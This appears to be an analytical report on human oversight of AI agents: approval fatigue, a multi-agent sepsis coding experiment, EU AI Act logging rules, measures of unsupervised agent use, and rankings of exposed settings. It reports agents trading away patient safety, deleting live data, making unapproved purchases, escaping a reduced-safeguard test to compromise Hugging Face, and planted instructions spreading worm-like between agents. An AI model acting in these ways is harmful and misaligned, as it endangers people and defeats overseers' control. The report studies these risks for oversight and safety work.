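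People asked to approve every action tire of it, and in Anthropic's tests they stopped fewer dangerous commands than an automated check did. That is one company's result for its own product, but human checks also let harmful comments through in the Reddit experiment. Some developers in Staufer and colleagues' index ask for approval less often. Four browser agents, for example, stopped only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

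### When every agent leaves safety to another

Adding reviewers does not help if each one assumes that safety is somebody else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens among AI agents by comparing a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide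 how much safety to give up to save money.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

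Records of the runs suggest that this happened because teams using Mythos Preview were less likely to test the whole program on real data, so they discovered the danger less often. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each coder had a module to finish, and no one was specifically responsible for the safety of the complete program. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

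The researchers then tried several remedies. The table compares the most promising with an ordinary team, with results averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of the gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
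|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it didn't lead them to test more. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant.

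Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety wasn't enough either. A company that only adds another agent as a checker may gain very little. But a safety lead that can change anything can do more damage, so its own actions need a good log.

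The results were less clear on other tasks. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap between teams and a single agent was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of that gap only for Opus 4.7. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. When Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, teams again did worse than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead did better.

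Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and they treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. They used another Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour, and gave it each run's outcome before the transcript. They instructed it to base its answers on quotations, but the outcome may still have influenced its classifications. The evidence for the safety lead's effect is stronger, because the researchers measured that effect from the finished programs.

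### What the law requires

Under *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 14* requires developers to enable human overseers to monitor a system, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

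None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, and that a system in use by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly.

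Many agents will not be covered by these duties. An agent that trades shares, buys office supplies or advertises shoes is generally not high-risk under the Act, though one designed to influence votes can be. An agent used in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and the July regulation narrowed that term to exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or improving performance. An agent that only makes a power grid more efficient might therefore fall outside the logging duty, even if its mistakes could cause a power cut.

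The duties also leave gaps in the audit trail. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where the log must include the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require the log to contain everything the agent read or to be kept where the agent can't access it. The rule on automation bias may not achieve much, since a tired reviewer can know about the bias and still approve too quickly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also describe how responsibility for reducing this bias is divided unevenly between the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them.

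General rules already require American brokers to supervise their AI agents. On 27 January 2026 the brokerage regulator FINRA published a post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, on the agents its members were starting to use, including some that execute trades. In it, FINRA executive Ruppert warns that an agent's complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, which makes auditing difficult. The post creates no new requirements. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) advises brokers to check whether their existing supervision and documentation are enough for systems that plan and act independently.

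### Are fuller records worth the cost?

The consolidated audit trail (CAT) shows how expensive a complete record can become. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million. That is about $1.60 per million events at 2024 volumes, but the system records trillions of events. In March 2026 the SEC approved shorter data retention and less processing (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026). The 2026 budget is about $156 million. In April the SEC asked the public whether to abolish the system, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*.

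Storing one agent's transcripts costs little. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each adds 200 kilobytes of text, a year's log takes up about 146 gigabytes, which costs roughly $3 a month to store at typical cloud prices. Reading the log and keeping it secure cost much more.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because an agent's transcript can contain customers' emails, medical details and passwords. That makes a complete record a valuable target, and a leak could be as damaging as the one at Moltbook. The SEC has reduced this risk in the CAT by letting the exchanges remove names, addresses and years of birth, so a single break-in no longer reveals every investor's name alongside their trades. Regulators can still get customer information from other sources, including an older system of requests to brokers, but this takes longer.

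Companies could handle agents' records similarly. The owner would remove passwords from the full transcript, encrypt it, and delete it after a set period, which should be longer for irreversible actions. An outside auditor would hold only the time of each action, the agent's identity, the model version and a digital fingerprint of the transcript. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a word, so after an accident the auditor could ask for the transcript and check that it was still the original.

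## Where is unsupervised use growing fastest?

Companies keep most of their agents' logs private, so nobody can count how many actions agents take without review. Researchers instead count published tools, companies that say they use agents, and requests to a single model provider. Any of these counts can rise even if unsupervised use does not.

### Tools, agents, actions and unsupervised actions

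Suppose an accounting firm installs 30 tools and deploys three agents, which take 5,000 actions (tool calls) in a month. A clerk approves each of the 200 payments. The other 4,800 actions, mostly lookups, go ahead without review and count as unsupervised.

If the firm adds 60 tools that its agents never use, the number of tools triples but the agents do nothing new. If it stops asking the clerk for approval, the numbers of tools, agents and actions stay the same, but 200 payments a month now go out unchecked. Only the count of unsupervised actions reflects this change, and it rises by just 4%, so it matters which actions lose their review as well as how many.

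Unsupervised actions are also the hardest of the four to observe. A tool's publisher can count downloads and a model's supplier can count tool calls, but neither can see whether somebody checked the result in the customer's system. The customer may not know either. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, 32 of 33 people said their agent could do things like edit files or run commands. Of ten people asked about human control in a different questionnaire, one said the agent acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, and four were unsure. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had agents they hadn't known about.

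### A million tool calls

The most direct measurement is Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the public API that other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude classified each call by type of work, risk and whether a person seemed to be involved.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls in Anthropic's study. Cosmic, a software company, reports the breakdown as 49.7% for software, 9.1% for back-office automation, 4.4% for marketing, 4.3% for sales and 4.0% for finance and accounting.

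A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. This is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none but rarely made the opposite mistake. So at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, probably had nobody involved. The share of unsupervised actions could be much higher, since a person can be involved in a task without reviewing each action before it takes effect.

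Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings classed 115 of 536 tools, or 21%, as irreversible. The studies used different definitions, but agents probably also use their most dangerous tools much less than their search and read tools. An agent that makes 2,000 calls a day would still take 16 irreversible actions at Anthropic's rate.

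Multiplying the two percentages implies that about 2,200 irreversible calls in the sample had no human involvement, but only if irreversible calls were as likely as any others to run without a person. Careful companies would have fewer, because they would guard these actions more closely.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Unsupervised use can therefore grow as people give agents harder work, even if no one changes a setting.

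The study also covers only one provider, and it analyzes each call in isolation, so it can't follow an agent through a whole task. It also can't reliably distinguish real work from tests. For example, one group of calls that scored high for autonomy consisted of cryptocurrency trades, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone had executed them.

### How people stop approving

Anthropic also studied its own coding agent, Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

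Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and about 17% of all interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. More than nine in ten turns ran without an interruption at either level of experience.

These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show how fast unsupervised use is growing. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, adding many beginners. The total number of unsupervised actions could have risen steeply even if the average user became more cautious.

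Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off by the summer. When the agent did ask for permission, users agreed 97% of the time. Most requests were probably harmless, but an experiment suggests that many people weren't reading them, so some actions that count as reviewed had little review. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

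That check became Claude Code's default on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, which people also use for work other than coding. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, in which a second agent reviews risky steps. Sessions that use it stop for human approval about 200 times less often, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026). These settings may make agents safer, but they also turn many supervised actions into unsupervised ones.

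The kind of work is changing too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent mainly on operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. The study excludes non-interactive sessions, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. These include runs started by a script or timer with nobody at the keyboard, so the data omit the least supervised use.

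Reports about whole tasks can hide unsupervised use, because a task with a person in charge can still contain thousands of actions that nobody reviewed. For example, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development but isn't fully autonomous in any part the company measures (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

### What agents could do

Stein counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI model classified each tool by the work it supports and by whether it reads data, analyses data or changes something. Human experts agreed with the model's read, analyse or change label in 81% of cases.

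Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers that mainly offered such tools received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of the tools, but servers for this work received only 5% of downloads.

Tools that let agents change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser. An agent can use a browser to test a website, buy a flight or post a message, and download counts don't show which. Some of what looks like software work may therefore belong to other settings.

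The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. The number of tools of all kinds grew 36-fold in the same 13 months, which gives little reason to think that payment tools spread faster than the rest. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.

Finance also stands out because its high-stakes occupations had many more action tools than the overall relationship between stakes and tool numbers predicted. Stein measured stakes using a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. The relationship is weak, since an occupation's stakes explained only about 3% of the variation in how many tools it had. In other high-stakes work, the tools mostly handled less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, processed images but didn't authorise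 prescriptions.

Tool counts have become easier to inflate. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so publishing a server now takes little effort. Many servers also disappear quickly, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 41.6% of confirmed servers gone when it measured again about 72 hours later.

Downloads are closer to actual use, but they count installations rather than calls. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while an agent that installs it once adds only one download, however often it calls the server. Stein's download data also leave out the ready-made connectors in chat apps. Software still leads by a wide margin on Smithery, a registry that records some actual use, where IT tools accounted for about 80% of uses, compared with 90% of downloads in the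 main data.

### What companies report

Consultants and software vendors ask companies directly about their use of agents. In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries and asked where organisations were "scaling" agents, meaning that use had gone beyond trials. The resulting report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists the results by business function.

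| Business function | Respondents whose organisation is scaling agents there |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Service operations | 9% |
| Product or service development | 9% |
| Marketing and sales | 8% |
| Human resources | 7% |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 5% |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 5% |
| Supply chain and inventory | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

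Software engineering leads marketing and sales by only two percentage points in the survey, whereas in Anthropic's data software had 11 times as many tool calls as marketing. The two results are compatible because the survey counts organisations rather than tool calls. A company with one marketing agent that sends a weekly report adds as much to the survey's marketing figure as a company with a thousand coding agents adds to the software figure.

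The survey also suggests slower growth than the tool counts do. A year earlier, according to McKinsey (2025), no more than 10% of respondents were scaling agents in any one function, so the highest figure has risen by only about two points. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents somewhere in the business rose from 27% to 40%, but among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Cost may be one reason, since about a fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI.

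Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, gives much larger numbers. Its *More AI agents now work in the US economy than there are* (2026) estimates that American and British companies have 7.2 million agents, up from about 3 million in January. Gravitee's estimate of 2.4 million fully autonomous agents would be a third of that total.

CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains how Gravitee estimated the January figure from a survey of 750 technology staff. The survey gave an average of 36.9 agents per company, which Gravitee multiplied by about 85,250, the number of American and British companies with at least 250 employees, to get about 3.1 million. A few very large answers can raise an average like this substantially. If 740 companies had 20 agents each and ten had 1,300, the average would be about 37.

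The increase since January may also be partly due to a change in who was surveyed. The first survey included practitioners as well as executives, while the second covered chief technology officers and vice-presidents of engineering. Gravitee announced the new total alongside a product for managing agents, so it had a commercial reason to prefer a large number. The estimate is too uncertain to use as a measure of unsupervised use, though none of this proves that it is too high.

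Other surveys suggest that full autonomy is less common. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) found that 15% of 360 IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying agents that needed no human oversight. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 13% of organisations reported fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Gravitee's, which count agents rather than organisations. The 53% group adds greatly to the volume of unsupervised actions, because low-risk actions are far more numerous than risky ones.

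### Doubling times

Doubling times put growth over different periods on the same scale:

doubling time = months between the two figures × ln 2 ÷ ln(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

For payment servers, this gives 13 × 0.693 ÷ ln(1,578 ÷ 47), or about 2.6 months. The table applies the formula to nine pairs of dated figures. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports two of these pairs, from OpenAI's data on people who use Codex individually. One pair gives the share of users who had set at least one task that would take a person an hour or more, and the other gives the share for tasks of eight hours or more.

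| What grew | Earlier | Later | Months | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public MCP tools | 4,888 | 177,436 | 13 | 2.5 |
| MCP servers with payment tools | 47 | 1,578 | 13 | 2.6 |
| Monthly downloads of MCP servers | 80,000 | 14 million | 13 | 1.7 |
| Agents in US and UK companies (Gravitee) | 3.1 million | 7.2 million | 6 | 4.9 |
| Large companies scaling agents | 27% | 40% | 12 | 21 |
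| Codex users setting an eight-hour task | 2.1% | 25.6% | 5 | 1.4 |
| Codex users setting a one-hour task | 35.4% | 70.2% | 5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Code sessions operating software | 14% | 21% | 6 | 10 |
| Length of Claude Code's longest turns | 25 minutes | 45 minutes | 3 | 3.5 |

None of these rows counts unsupervised actions. The last one comes closest, because the agent works through a long turn without a person stepping in, but it describes only the longest turn in a thousand. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

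In Codex, the share of people setting eight-hour tasks rose by 23.5 percentage points, and the share setting one-hour tasks rose by a similar amount, 34.8 points. The eight-hour share doubled nearly four times as fast mainly because so few people were setting tasks that long in December 2025. The one-hour share can't double again because it is already above 50%.

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active OpenAI users at outside organisations who used Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026. A doubling time calculated from these figures is almost meaningless because the starting share is so close to zero. It would be 2.4 months if "just above 0%" means 1%, but 1.3 months if it means 0.1%.

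### Volume and growth have different answers

As a made-up example, suppose agents take 50 million unsupervised actions a month in software, growing by 10% a month, and 50,000 in payments, doubling every month. Payments are growing ten times as fast in percentage terms, but in the next month software adds 5 million actions and payments add only 50,000. Someone trying to prevent the most failures would therefore start with software. If both rates continued, payments would overtake software within a year. Growth that fast rarely lasts, but it can justify setting limits early.

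By volume, the best answer is software and cloud systems. Software is far ahead in both Anthropic's tool calls and Stein's downloads, although neither dataset measures review separately for each kind of work. Back-office work came second in Anthropic's sample, with 9.1% of calls. Even if nobody reviewed those, software would have more unreviewed calls as long as people left more than about 18% of its calls unreviewed. That seems very likely, given how often Claude Code users turn off approval. This conclusion applies only to one provider's customers, and other providers' agents could be doing a different mix of work.

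It is much less certain which setting has the highest growth rate, because no setting has a count of unsupervised actions over time. Share trading by private investors is probably the best candidate, since Robinhood went from no agentic accounts in May 2026 to about 200,000 within months. Because that count started at zero, it gives no meaningful doubling time, and many of those agents may only look up prices or ask before they trade. The case for payments is weaker, because payment tools grew only as fast as other tools and the sums that agents spend through x402 are still tiny. Advertising platforms opened their controls to outside agents in 2026, but nobody has published comparable counts for advertising or for power and water systems.

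Software probably also has the largest increase in the number of unsupervised actions, even if its percentage growth is lower. It started with the most, and the main coding agents are replacing human approval with automated checks. Within software, the ten-month doubling time for operating live systems understates its growth, because it measures only the share of sessions. If total sessions doubled while that share rose from 14% to 21%, the number of sessions spent operating live systems tripled.

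## Which settings are most exposed?

Wang and Saxena, who tested trading agents in a market simulation, also compare seven kinds of work in which agents act with real authority. They rate each kind on six properties that make a misled agent more dangerous.

| | Outsiders write what the agent reads | Affects what others do | Harm looks normal | Hard to undo | Harm outpaces review | Only the model prevents harm |
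|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Cryptocurrency | High | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Software engineering | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Healthcare | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Law | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Payments and commerce | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
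| Scientific laboratories | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

Trading is high on all six properties. Outsiders write the news that agents read, each order changes the price others see, and a loss caused by an attack looks like bad luck. Orders are also hard to reverse and complete before anyone can review them, and the academic designs leave safety to the model. Payments depend less on the model for safety because spending limits, identity checks and fraud scoring apply to every payer. The bank's software enforces these checks, so an agent that has been tricked into attempting a bad payment can't override them.

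Wang and Saxena call these ratings their own assessment. They give a reason for each rating but no thresholds for high, medium and low. They chose the six properties because trading agents have them, so trading was likely to rank highest. None of the six properties measures the size of the loss.

Two of the ratings depend on the product. American brokers check orders outside the model, so "medium" would be a better rating in the last column for a retail trading account. The low rating for payments fits cards but not x402, where no bank checks the transfer.

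### Eight settings on five criteria

The next table applies this report's five criteria to typical agents in late 2026, with cyber attack and defence scored separately. The scores are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections. "High" is always worse, so a high score for monitoring means failures are hard to notice.

| Setting | Speed | Irreversibility | Adversaries | Stakes | Monitoring | Main reason |
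|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operations | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Deletion takes seconds, but backups often help and logs are good |
| Physical systems | Medium | High | Low | High | Low | Repairs can take months, but agents mostly advise and staff watch large grids |
| Cyber attack | Medium | High | Low | High | High | Damage can spread beyond the target, and victims rarely see the agent's logs |
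| Cyber defence | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High | Isolating a machine is easy to undo, but a wrongly closed alert hides an intruder |
| Trading | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Orders complete almost at once and others profit from errors, but most accounts are small |
| Payments and procurement | Medium | Medium | High | Low | High | Caps limit most purchases, but a bad deal looks like a normal one |
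| Advertising and persuasion | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High | A false claim can raise sales, and a correction won't reach everyone |
| Social platforms | High | High | High | Low | High | Posts appear at once and deception is hard to spot, but most failures hurt few people |

The cyber attack row covers only damage the attacker didn't intend, because deliberate harm isn't a failure of the agent. Its adversary score is low because defenders who trick an attacking agent usually protect the victim.

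### Two sets of weights

In ranking the settings, low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. With equal weights, a setting's total is the sum of its five scores. The alternative weighting counts irreversibility and stakes three times each, which suits someone who mainly wants to avoid severe, lasting harm. Xu and colleagues give irreversibility even more influence, because they multiply everything else in their score by it.

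| Setting | Equal weights | Place | Severity weights | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 13 | 1= | 23 | 2 |
| Social platforms | 13 | 1= | 21 | 5 |
| Cyber attack | 12 | 3= | 24 | 1 |
| Cyber defence | 12 | 3= | 20 | 6 |
| Advertising and persuasion | 12 | 3= | 22 | 3= |
| Payments and procurement | 11 | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Cloud operations | 10 | 7= | 18 | 7 |
| Physical systems | 10 | 7= | 22 | 3= |

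Physical systems move the most, rising from joint last to joint third. Social platforms fall from joint first to fifth, because under equal weights the speed of a post offsets the small number of people it usually harms. Trading stays near the top under both weightings.

The equal-weight totals range only from 10 to 13, so changing one or two scores can reorder them. For example, Wang and Saxena rate software engineering high for outsiders' influence and for harm that looks normal, partly because a hidden flaw in code looks like ordinary code. Cloud operations scores lower on both in this report's table because the table focuses on commands agents run on live systems, where an outage is obvious. Using Wang and Saxena's ratings wherever the two tables overlap would raise cloud operations from 10 to 12, level with cyber defence.

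### Severity, volume and detection

A single total also hides differences that matter in practice. The settings come out in a different order for each of these questions:

- **Harm from one bad failure:** physical systems, cyber attack, cyber defence, trading, cloud operations, advertising, payments and procurement, social platforms. Cyber defence ranks above trading because faulty security software can disable millions of computers at once, as CrowdStrike's update did.
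- **Volume of unsupervised action:** cloud operations come first, given software's large lead in the available usage data. Physical systems are probably last. The data are too thin to put the other six in order.
- **Difficulty of detection:** advertising, cyber attack, payments and procurement, social platforms, cyber defence, trading, cloud operations, physical systems. Advertising comes first because the advertiser's own figures can improve while the campaign misleads people.

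Cloud operations are therefore the most exposed setting today if the concern is the number of failures. They may also have the largest total loss, despite their low score in the table, because expected loss depends on the number of actions as well as the harm from each. Trading is the strongest candidate for a setting where each unsupervised action is risky. The worst single failure would probably involve physical systems, but only if operators gave agents direct control of them.

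The order for harm agrees with the risk tiers of Syed and colleagues, which also place critical infrastructure above code deployment and financial accounts.

### Do incident counts agree?

Cloud operations have far more reported incidents than the other settings. Cyera searched 7,246 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage by agents in businesses, 188 of them without an attacker. Its breakdown by type of damage includes 65 cases of deleted data or code, 30 of disrupted services or physical systems, 23 of silently corrupted records and 19 of financial harm. Coding agents caused the great majority of the deletions. Trading accounts for very few cases, since even the 19 cases of financial harm include runaway computing bills.

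The figures are rough. Cyera's categories add up to 218 cases, so some cases must be counted twice or come from outside the 188. Cyera also says that PocketOS permanently lost some data, but PocketOS got its data back. Cyera sells data security, and it used an AI model to sort the reports before its staff reviewed them.

More basically, a failure enters such a collection only if someone notices it, makes it public and describes it well enough for a researcher to find. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures in cloud operations, and companies notice 80% of them and publish 5% of those. The public record would contain 40 cases. If agents also make 4,000 bad purchases in procurement, but companies notice only 5% and publish 1% of those, the record would contain two, and procurement would look twenty times safer than cloud operations despite having four times as many failures.

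Settings with good logs therefore look worse. Programmers also routinely report faults in public, and several of Cyera's examples come from the public issue tracker for Claude Code. Purchasing managers don't routinely publicize the overpriced contracts they discover, and they have some reason to keep quiet.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents mixes how often people report harm, how widely they use a system, and how often each use causes harm. Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Wider use of coding agents could explain the rise even if each agent became safer. Entries also vary greatly in size. When Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, 12 entries from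 2025 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations.

Other collections have similar limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosures about agents, including 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which harmed someone. The paper warns that its counts depend on who publishes and cannot measure the risk of using an agent. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, one research website was the main source for 75, and ten sources supplied just over half. The records also contain too little information on reversibility and financial loss to compare settings on either.

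For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 695 incidents from two public databases. They then checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in all.

The bias is probably strongest for advertising and social platforms. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of incidents involving children, databases are likely to undercount subtle persuasion because it rarely produces an event that anyone can report.

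Counts also can't rule out a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the Bank's warning as a hazard because the feared crash has not occurred. Trading can therefore score high for exposure and still add almost nothing to a count of losses.

Private surveys suggest that public collections contain only a small fraction of the incidents agents cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that 65% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey said agents had caused at least one security incident in the past year. Many of these incidents may have been minor, and a company that sells agent security helped with the research, but the conclusion would hold even if the true share were a tenth of that.

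The counts still prove that some kinds of failure happen, such as agents destroying live data without any attacker. They are also consistent with the view that cloud operations have the most failures, but they don't show how the other settings rank.

### Does design matter more than the setting?

Ranking settings may distract from the choices that determine how bad a failure is. Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* attributes the PocketOS deletion to four features of the deployment, including the lack of human approval for destructive commands. A company could change any of the four while using the same model for the same work.

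The scores support this objection. On the scale above, the PocketOS deletion gets 11 points with equal weights: high for speed and irreversibility, medium for adversaries and stakes, and low for monitoring. Railway's new 48-hour delay, which ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* also reports, lowers speed and irreversibility to "low" and the total to 7. This one design change lowers the score by four points, more than the three points that separate the highest and lowest settings. Some of this difference is expected, because each setting's score averages good and bad designs.

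Wang and colleagues also found, across 695 incidents, that what users could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much work an agent did before involving them again. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had needed approval before paying, the journalist could have rejected the purchase. In another case, an attacker got into a trading agent's control panel and tricked it into moving about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. Nobody saw the queued instructions before the money left, although a queue is a natural place to add a delay and an alert.

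This evidence comes from incident reports rather than from running the same agent under two designs. It makes it very plausible that design matters, but it cannot show how much harm a particular safeguard prevents.

The limits of design also depend on the setting. A cloud provider can make deletion reversible for everyone. A broker can cap an account and freeze its orders, but cannot make the other side of a trade return the money or stop strangers from spreading rumours. Keeping only a little money in the agent's account lowers the investor's stakes, but reduces trading's score only from 13 to 12.

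A company should therefore rank its own deployments and use the ranking of settings as a starting point for those it hasn't examined. A coding agent with an old access token and unrestricted permissions should rank above a trading agent with $100 and no access to anything else. The setting then helps the company see which of the remaining risks it can remove itself.

### When a failure crosses into another setting

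Failures can also spread from one setting to another, which ranking the settings separately does not capture. In July 2026, agents broke out of a controlled test in which their developers had reduced the safeguards, and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports the case alongside a survey of 600 security chiefs, who said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. An agent with the right credentials could reach many other systems in that time.

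Failures can spread between settings through credentials and shared inputs. A coding agent that finds the login for a company's advertising account can change the company's campaigns, even if nobody intended it to do marketing. A false post on a social platform may hurt few of its readers directly, but it can make trading agents sell. People can also spread errors. Wang and Saxena give the example of lawyers who copied a chatbot's invented citations into court filings, where other people and agents could read them.

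In these last two cases, an error spreads even though nobody has hijacked the agents that pass it on. A planted instruction can also spread like a computer worm, with each hijacked agent sending it to others. Wang and Saxena describe the early stage with a simple formula:

new infections per infected agent = agents that read each message × chance that a reader follows the instruction and passes it on

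An outbreak can keep growing if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. In one benchmark, planted instructions succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model tested. At that rate, if ten agents read each message, each infected agent infects an average of 1.07 others, and a single infected agent has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak that never dies out. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%. These figures are upper estimates, because an agent may follow an instruction without passing it on, and newer models may resist better. But a forum that every agent reads is risky even if each agent is fairly hard to fool, because the expected number of infections rises with the number of readers.

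Agents that share a model can fail in several settings at once, even if they never exchange messages. Stein notes that agents' actions are often faster and more correlated than those of the people they replace. Using models from several suppliers may reduce this risk less than it seems to. Wang and Saxena cite research on more than 350 language models which found that, on one test, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

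The potential for failures to spread affects the rankings of cloud operations and social platforms most. Cloud systems hold the credentials for many other kinds of work, and social platforms supply text that agents elsewhere read. Raising the stakes by one level for each puts social platforms alone in first place under equal weights. Under severity weights, social platforms rise from fifth to joint first with cyber attack, and cloud operations rise from seventh to sixth. The one-level increase is a judgement, because most of the evidence on spread comes from simulations and laboratory attacks, and there are few documented cases like Hugging Face.

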